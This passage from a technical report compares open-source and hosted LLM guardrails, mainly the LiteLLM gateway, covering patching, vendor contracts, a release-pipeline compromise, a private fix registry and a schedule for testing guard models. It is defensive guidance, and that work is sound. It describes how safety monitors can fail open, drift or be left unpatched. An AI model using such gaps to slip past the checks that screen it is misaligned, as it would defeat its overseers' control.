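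Failing closed is usually right if a missed item could do serious harm, such as a request that lets the assistant move money. But then an overloaded guard model can stop the whole service, so for questions about opening hours, the bank might prefer to fail open and record the unchecked requests for later review. Either way, the bank should test its choice before launch by disconnecting the guard model, delaying its replies and replacing them with unreadable ones. In live use, an alarm should go off when the share of requests without a verdict rises, because a system that fails open will otherwise seem to be working normally.

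## Ongoing validation of open-source and proprietary guardrails compared

Deployers have to test detection quality themselves, whoever supplies the guardrail. Responsibility for the other recurring work depends on how the deployer gets the software. A bank, for example, can run an open-source guardrail with or without a paid support contract, or send its text to a vendor's closed service.

Many deployers will combine open-source and proprietary guardrails. LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* recommends Amazon's closed Bedrock Guardrails for content filtering and LiteLLM's own filter for simple patterns. A bank that followed this advice would run an open gateway with a closed detector and would have different tasks for each.

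### Who does which task

| Task | Self-run open source | Open source with paid support | Closed hosted service | Evidence the deployer can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Deployer | Deployer | Vendor | A full SBOM for self-run software; for a hosted service, whatever list the vendor agrees to share |
| Patching | Maintainer writes the fix, deployer installs it | The same, sometimes with earlier notice | Vendor | The installed version; for a hosted service, the vendor's word |
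| Release verification | Deployer | Deployer | Vendor | Hashes, signatures and file comparisons; usually nothing for a hosted service |
| Security audit | Maintainer, or a deployer that pays for one | The same | Vendor | Published reports and the code itself; for a hosted service, a SOC 2 report or a summary |
| Detection tests | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Its own results |
| Incident notice | Maintainer publishes, deployer has to look | Maintainer also contacts customers | Vendor | Public advisories, or notices that the contract requires |

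Paid support changes little in this table. Under LiteLLM's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company is responsible for its documented features, its official Docker image and security patches. The deployer is responsible for the infrastructure, for keeping the gateway running and for any code it adds. That includes custom guardrails, even though they run inside the gateway's process. If the bank writes its own fraud check, LiteLLM isn't responsible for what the check misses.

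A paid licence doesn't cover the third-party projects a product integrates with either. LiteLLM lists an integration with LLM Guard among the features that need an Enterprise licence, but buying it won't bring new security patches to LLM Guard, which has been archived since July.

Third parties can also provide support. Chainguard offers its own regularly updated image of LiteLLM to organisations with access to its registry. Using this image reduces the patching a deployer has to do, but the deployer must also trust Chainguard. It must also check a different signature, because LiteLLM's signing identity matches only the images that LiteLLM signs, according to LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide*.

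The same guide's checklist for safe upgrades is to verify the image, test it in staging, change the pinned reference, deploy, and confirm that the gateway is healthy. A healthy gateway can still let every harmful request through, so the deployer should add a detection test in staging and run it on the same kind of package it will deploy. According to LiteLLM's *v1.99.0* release notes, the company built that version's PyPI package and Docker image from different commits and expected them to work the same way.

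### What a contract adds

LiteLLM publishes many of its commercial terms. It emails Enterprise customers about major security updates seven days before it tells the public. Every licence includes support by email or in a shared Slack channel. Customers can also buy round-the-clock support with a response time of one hour for the most severe faults and 72 hours for security patches.

A buyer should ask when the 72 hours start and whether they end with a reply or a working patch. If a flaw became public before there was a fix, and attackers exploited it as quickly as they did LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw, a patch released 72 hours later would arrive a day and a half after the first attacks.

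Deployers can easily check some of the supplier's evidence. LiteLLM says that the free scanner grype finds no high or critical vulnerabilities in its Docker images, and a deployer can run grype on the same images. Customers can also request LiteLLM's SOC 2 report and incident response policy, but they can't reproduce these.

LiteLLM's Enterprise page doesn't mention audit rights or liability, so a buyer has to check the contract for them or negotiate them. Most of LiteLLM's code is public, so a right to inspect it would add little. Given how the October compromise happened, a right to inspect the release process would be more useful. With a closed service, the buyer would also need the right to inspect the code and the guard model.

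Suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. A bank paying $60,000 a year could lose far more than that if a thief used its model keys or if its customers' data leaked. These terms give the supplier a reason to be careful, but they seldom cover the whole loss.

Testing rights matter most for hosted services, where the vendor might mistake several hundred harmful test prompts for abuse and suspend the deployer's account. A deployer can run the same attacks on its own copy of LiteLLM without permission. A contract for a hosted service should allow regular testing, preferably from a separate account, and let the deployer share the results, since some software contracts forbid customers to publish benchmarks.

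The deployer should also find out how to report the flaws it discovers. LiteLLM prefers reports through a web form that leads to its bug bounty programme, and it requires a video of the complete exploit to discourage low-quality AI reports. This requirement probably saves its staff a lot of time, but a deployer who notices suspicious code and can't exploit it may have trouble reporting it.

None of these terms is evidence that the software works. LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* include one about an Enterprise customer whose gateways repeatedly ran out of memory in September 2026 after it installed version 1.100.0. One process reached 61 GB, and thousands of requests failed. LiteLLM had merged a fix on 3 September but released 1.100.0 as stable two days later without it. The fault appeared only when the model provider was failing and Redis, the gateway's temporary data store,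 was unreachable. The customer might have found the fault by testing the new version with both disconnected.

### Frozen versions and hosted updates

A deployer can keep an open-source guardrail's code, weights and settings unchanged, and it should then give nearly the same verdicts next year. However, its security flaws will also remain. LiteLLM counted 89 security fixes in its May update and 79 in its August update. Many were probably minor, but a LiteLLM gateway left unchanged since April would have none of them.

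Maintainers also stop supporting old versions. LiteLLM releases a new stable version line every Tuesday, after about a week of testing, according to its *Release Cycle*. From 29 June 2026, it supported only the four newest lines. Each line was therefore supported for about four weeks, or about three for a deployer who waited a week before installing. In *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot*, LiteLLM announced a one-month trial of long-term support from early November and paused the four-line policy during the trial. Unless long-term support becomes permanent, a deployer who wants security patches can't stay on one LiteLLM version for much longer than a month.

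Each upgrade brings its own risk. In July, LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke prompt caching, which saves money by reusing earlier work, for people using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock. Among customers who reported the problem, the share of requests that used the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers were still correct, so an upgrade test that checked only answers would have missed the problem.

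Changes in surrounding services can affect a guardrail even when its own version is frozen. In February, Claude Code began sending headers that some model providers rejected. The LiteLLM gateway passed them on and the requests failed, so a deployer could have had an outage without changing its gateway. Anthropic is also moving the safety classifier for Claude Code's auto mode to the server side. LiteLLM had to add support for forwarding the information this classifier needs, and a gateway frozen at an older version may not forward it.

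The vendor patches a hosted service. When LiteLLM announced an authentication flaw, CVE-2026-48710, in June, it had already updated every LiteLLM Cloud environment, according to its *20 posts tagged with "security"*. At that point, deployers who ran the gateway themselves were protected only if they had already upgraded for some other reason.

But the vendor can also change what the service detects, as probably happened with Lakera Guard, whose false positive rate rose by 4.3 points between two runs of the *BELLS-O* benchmark. The same rise on the bank's traffic would produce 43,000 more false alarms for every million harmless requests a month. The bank would have to notice this itself, and it couldn't go back to the old version unless the vendor still offered it.

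A contract can reduce this problem if the vendor agrees to announce changes, say, 30 days ahead and to keep the old version available until then. The deployer could then run both versions on the same cases before switching. The deployer would still need to test regularly, because results can change even for a named version, as GPT-5.2's did in the same benchmark.

### LiteLLM's private registry

On 6 October 2026, LiteLLM finished a fix for a critical flaw that affected only gateways with an Enterprise licence. An attacker without an account could become an administrator, and on some gateways could then run code on the server. LiteLLM put patched versions in a private registry and gave its customers credentials to download them, instead of publishing the fix.

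AI models can work out a flaw from its public fix, so Jensen and colleagues now assume that attacks start when a fixed version comes out, even before any advisory. The private registry gives customers time to upgrade before then.

The trial lasted until 27 October, a week longer than LiteLLM had intended. Setting up the registry was easier than making sure every affected customer knew about the fix and had installed it. LiteLLM asked any customers it had failed to notify to get in touch. A contractual right to early notice is of little use if the emails go to someone who has left the company or doesn't read them.

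The October compromise happened during this trial, and customers running the private enterprise release were not affected. LiteLLM had built the registry to hide fixes from attackers, so this protection was a side effect. It may not protect customers next time, since an attacker who controls the whole GitHub organisation may be able to tamper with private releases too.

The trial may have made the compromise more likely. LiteLLM had to build, test and publish each release twice, and its release engineers spent most of three weeks on backports, which are fixes adapted for older versions. Wang gives backports as one reason the company relaxed its approval rule just before the attack. LiteLLM hasn't said that the registry caused the change, but the registry was adding work for the same engineers at the time. The attacker could have relaxed the rule themselves, so the trial probably had little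 effect on the outcome.

LiteLLM opened a permanent version of the registry on 12 November, and fixes for the most severe Trail of Bits findings are due to go there first.

Free users have to wait longer for these fixes. The delay didn't hurt them in the October trial, because the flaw didn't affect them, but the Trail of Bits fixes may well concern code that everyone runs. If LiteLLM keeps a fix private for three weeks, its customers can upgrade before attackers see the patch. Free users can't upgrade until the patch is public and attackers can see it too. Some outsiders may know about the flaws before then, because independent researchers had reported some of them.

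Other open-source developers disagree about this kind of secrecy. Brockmeier (2025), in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*, reports that the maintainer of libxml2, a widely used XML parser, rejected embargoes altogether, partly because so many organisations used the project without supporting it. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes as a coordinator for large projects that keep flaws private for at most 90 days. He says the volume of reports has left their processes "bursting at the seams".

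Obenour (2026) thinks users can no longer wait for releases and must look through individual commits. Few deployers could do that for LiteLLM. Obenour would like Linux to adopt the security policy of the Xen Project, which makes virtualisation software and gives advance notice of vulnerabilities to operators and distributors that meet its criteria. LiteLLM could give the same notice to free users who run large or sensitive gateways, and it says it is considering how to include open-source users. However, each new recipient makes a leak more likely.

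LiteLLM's reason is convincing for its customers, but a private fix does almost nothing for free users. A published maximum delay would be fairer, because free users could plan for it. Until LiteLLM sets one, teams that run the public package should keep the gateway off the open internet. Exploiting the October flaw required network access to the gateway, so a private network would have blocked most attackers even without a patch.

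### A validation schedule

The low-risk version below suits an assistant that answers questions about opening hours, and the high-risk version suits one that can influence a loan decision or move money. Most intervals are inferences from the cases in the earlier sections, because the standards usually list a task without specifying how often to do it.

| When | Low-risk version | High-risk version | Reason | Basis |
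|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-run tool or guard model has a new version | Check the signature and run 300 harmful and 300 harmless cases | Also compare the files with the last release and run the full test set on both versions | A signed release can be malicious, and a genuine one can detect less | The UK code asks for new tests of other developers' models before use; the rest is inference |
| A vendor announces a change | Run the same 600 cases within a week | Run the full set on both versions before switching | The deployer may be unable to go back later | Inference |
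| Someone reports a malicious release | Search for it and revoke exposed keys the same day | Start within an hour, day or night | In October, the attacker was testing stolen keys within about four and a half hours | Inference |
| Matching the SBOM with new advisories | Daily | Hourly | Matching is cheap, and the databases already add their own delay | NIST's SSDF asks for continued checks; the intervals are inference |
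| Sending known harmful requests through the live system | Daily | Hourly | They reveal a guardrail that has stopped running | Inference |
| Testing a hosted detector | Every three months | Monthly | The vendor can change it without notice | Inference |
| Reviewing a sample of allowed requests | Every three months | Weekly | Users start asking for new things | The EU AI Act will require monitoring of high-risk systems; the intervals are inference |
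| Routine upgrade of a self-run tool | Before support for the version ends | Monthly, or sooner if support ends | An unsupported version gets no security patches | The maintainer's support policy; the monthly interval is inference |
| Reading the supplier's audit report and contract | Yearly | Yearly, and after any incident | A SOC 2 report commonly covers three to twelve months, and ISO 27001 has yearly checks | Usual audit practice; the check after incidents is inference |

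The 600 cases are enough to detect a large change. Suppose that, of the 300 harmful cases, a hosted detector now misses 20 that it caught last month and catches 5 that it missed. Recall has fallen by five points, and McNemar's test gives (20 − 5)² ÷ 25 = 9.0. A value this high would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. A one-point fall would mean only three more misses, which the deployer couldn't distinguish from chance, so a high-risk deployer needs a larger set.

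A team that uses only a hosted service can skip the file comparisons and routine upgrades, except for any software the vendor asks it to install. A team that runs a frozen guard model doesn't need to repeat the full test every month, because the model can't change by itself. The team still has to review live traffic, since customers' requests can change.

### Whether open-source tools need more validation

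Open-source and proprietary guardrails need much the same software checks. Both have dependencies, a release pipeline and a guard model that makes mistakes. A closed licence doesn't make any of these parts safer, so somebody has to examine them in either case. People who say that open-source guardrails need more validation are usually thinking of the work that falls to the deployer.

Total hours can still be higher for open source, because deployers repeat one another's work. If 100 organisations each spend a day every month verifying and installing a new version, they spend 1,200 days a year. A vendor that runs one service for all of them might spend 12 days. Open-source users can avoid some of this repetition by sharing results. For example, Wiz published its LiteLLM findings, and LiteLLM published hashes of releases that it had compared with the source. But each deployer still has to secure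 its own configuration.

Many deployers don't do even that. Besides default keys and missing logins, Shriki reports an authentication bypass in LiteLLM that was exploitable on hundreds of gateways on the internet. A competent vendor would have configured and patched these gateways for their owners. A small team with nobody to maintain a gateway is therefore probably safer with a hosted service, particularly for a low-risk assistant.

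A hosted detector needs more frequent tests of its detection quality than a frozen open model does.

Open source has its clearest advantage when a deployer has to prove that someone carried out the checks. A bank's auditor, for example, can compare the installed files with the source, repeat the vulnerability scan and rerun the guard model on last year's cases. With a closed service, the auditor can repeat the detection tests but has to accept the vendor's account of most of the rest. From outside, a vendor that patches within an hour can look the same as one that takes a month, until an attacker exploits the unpatched flaw.
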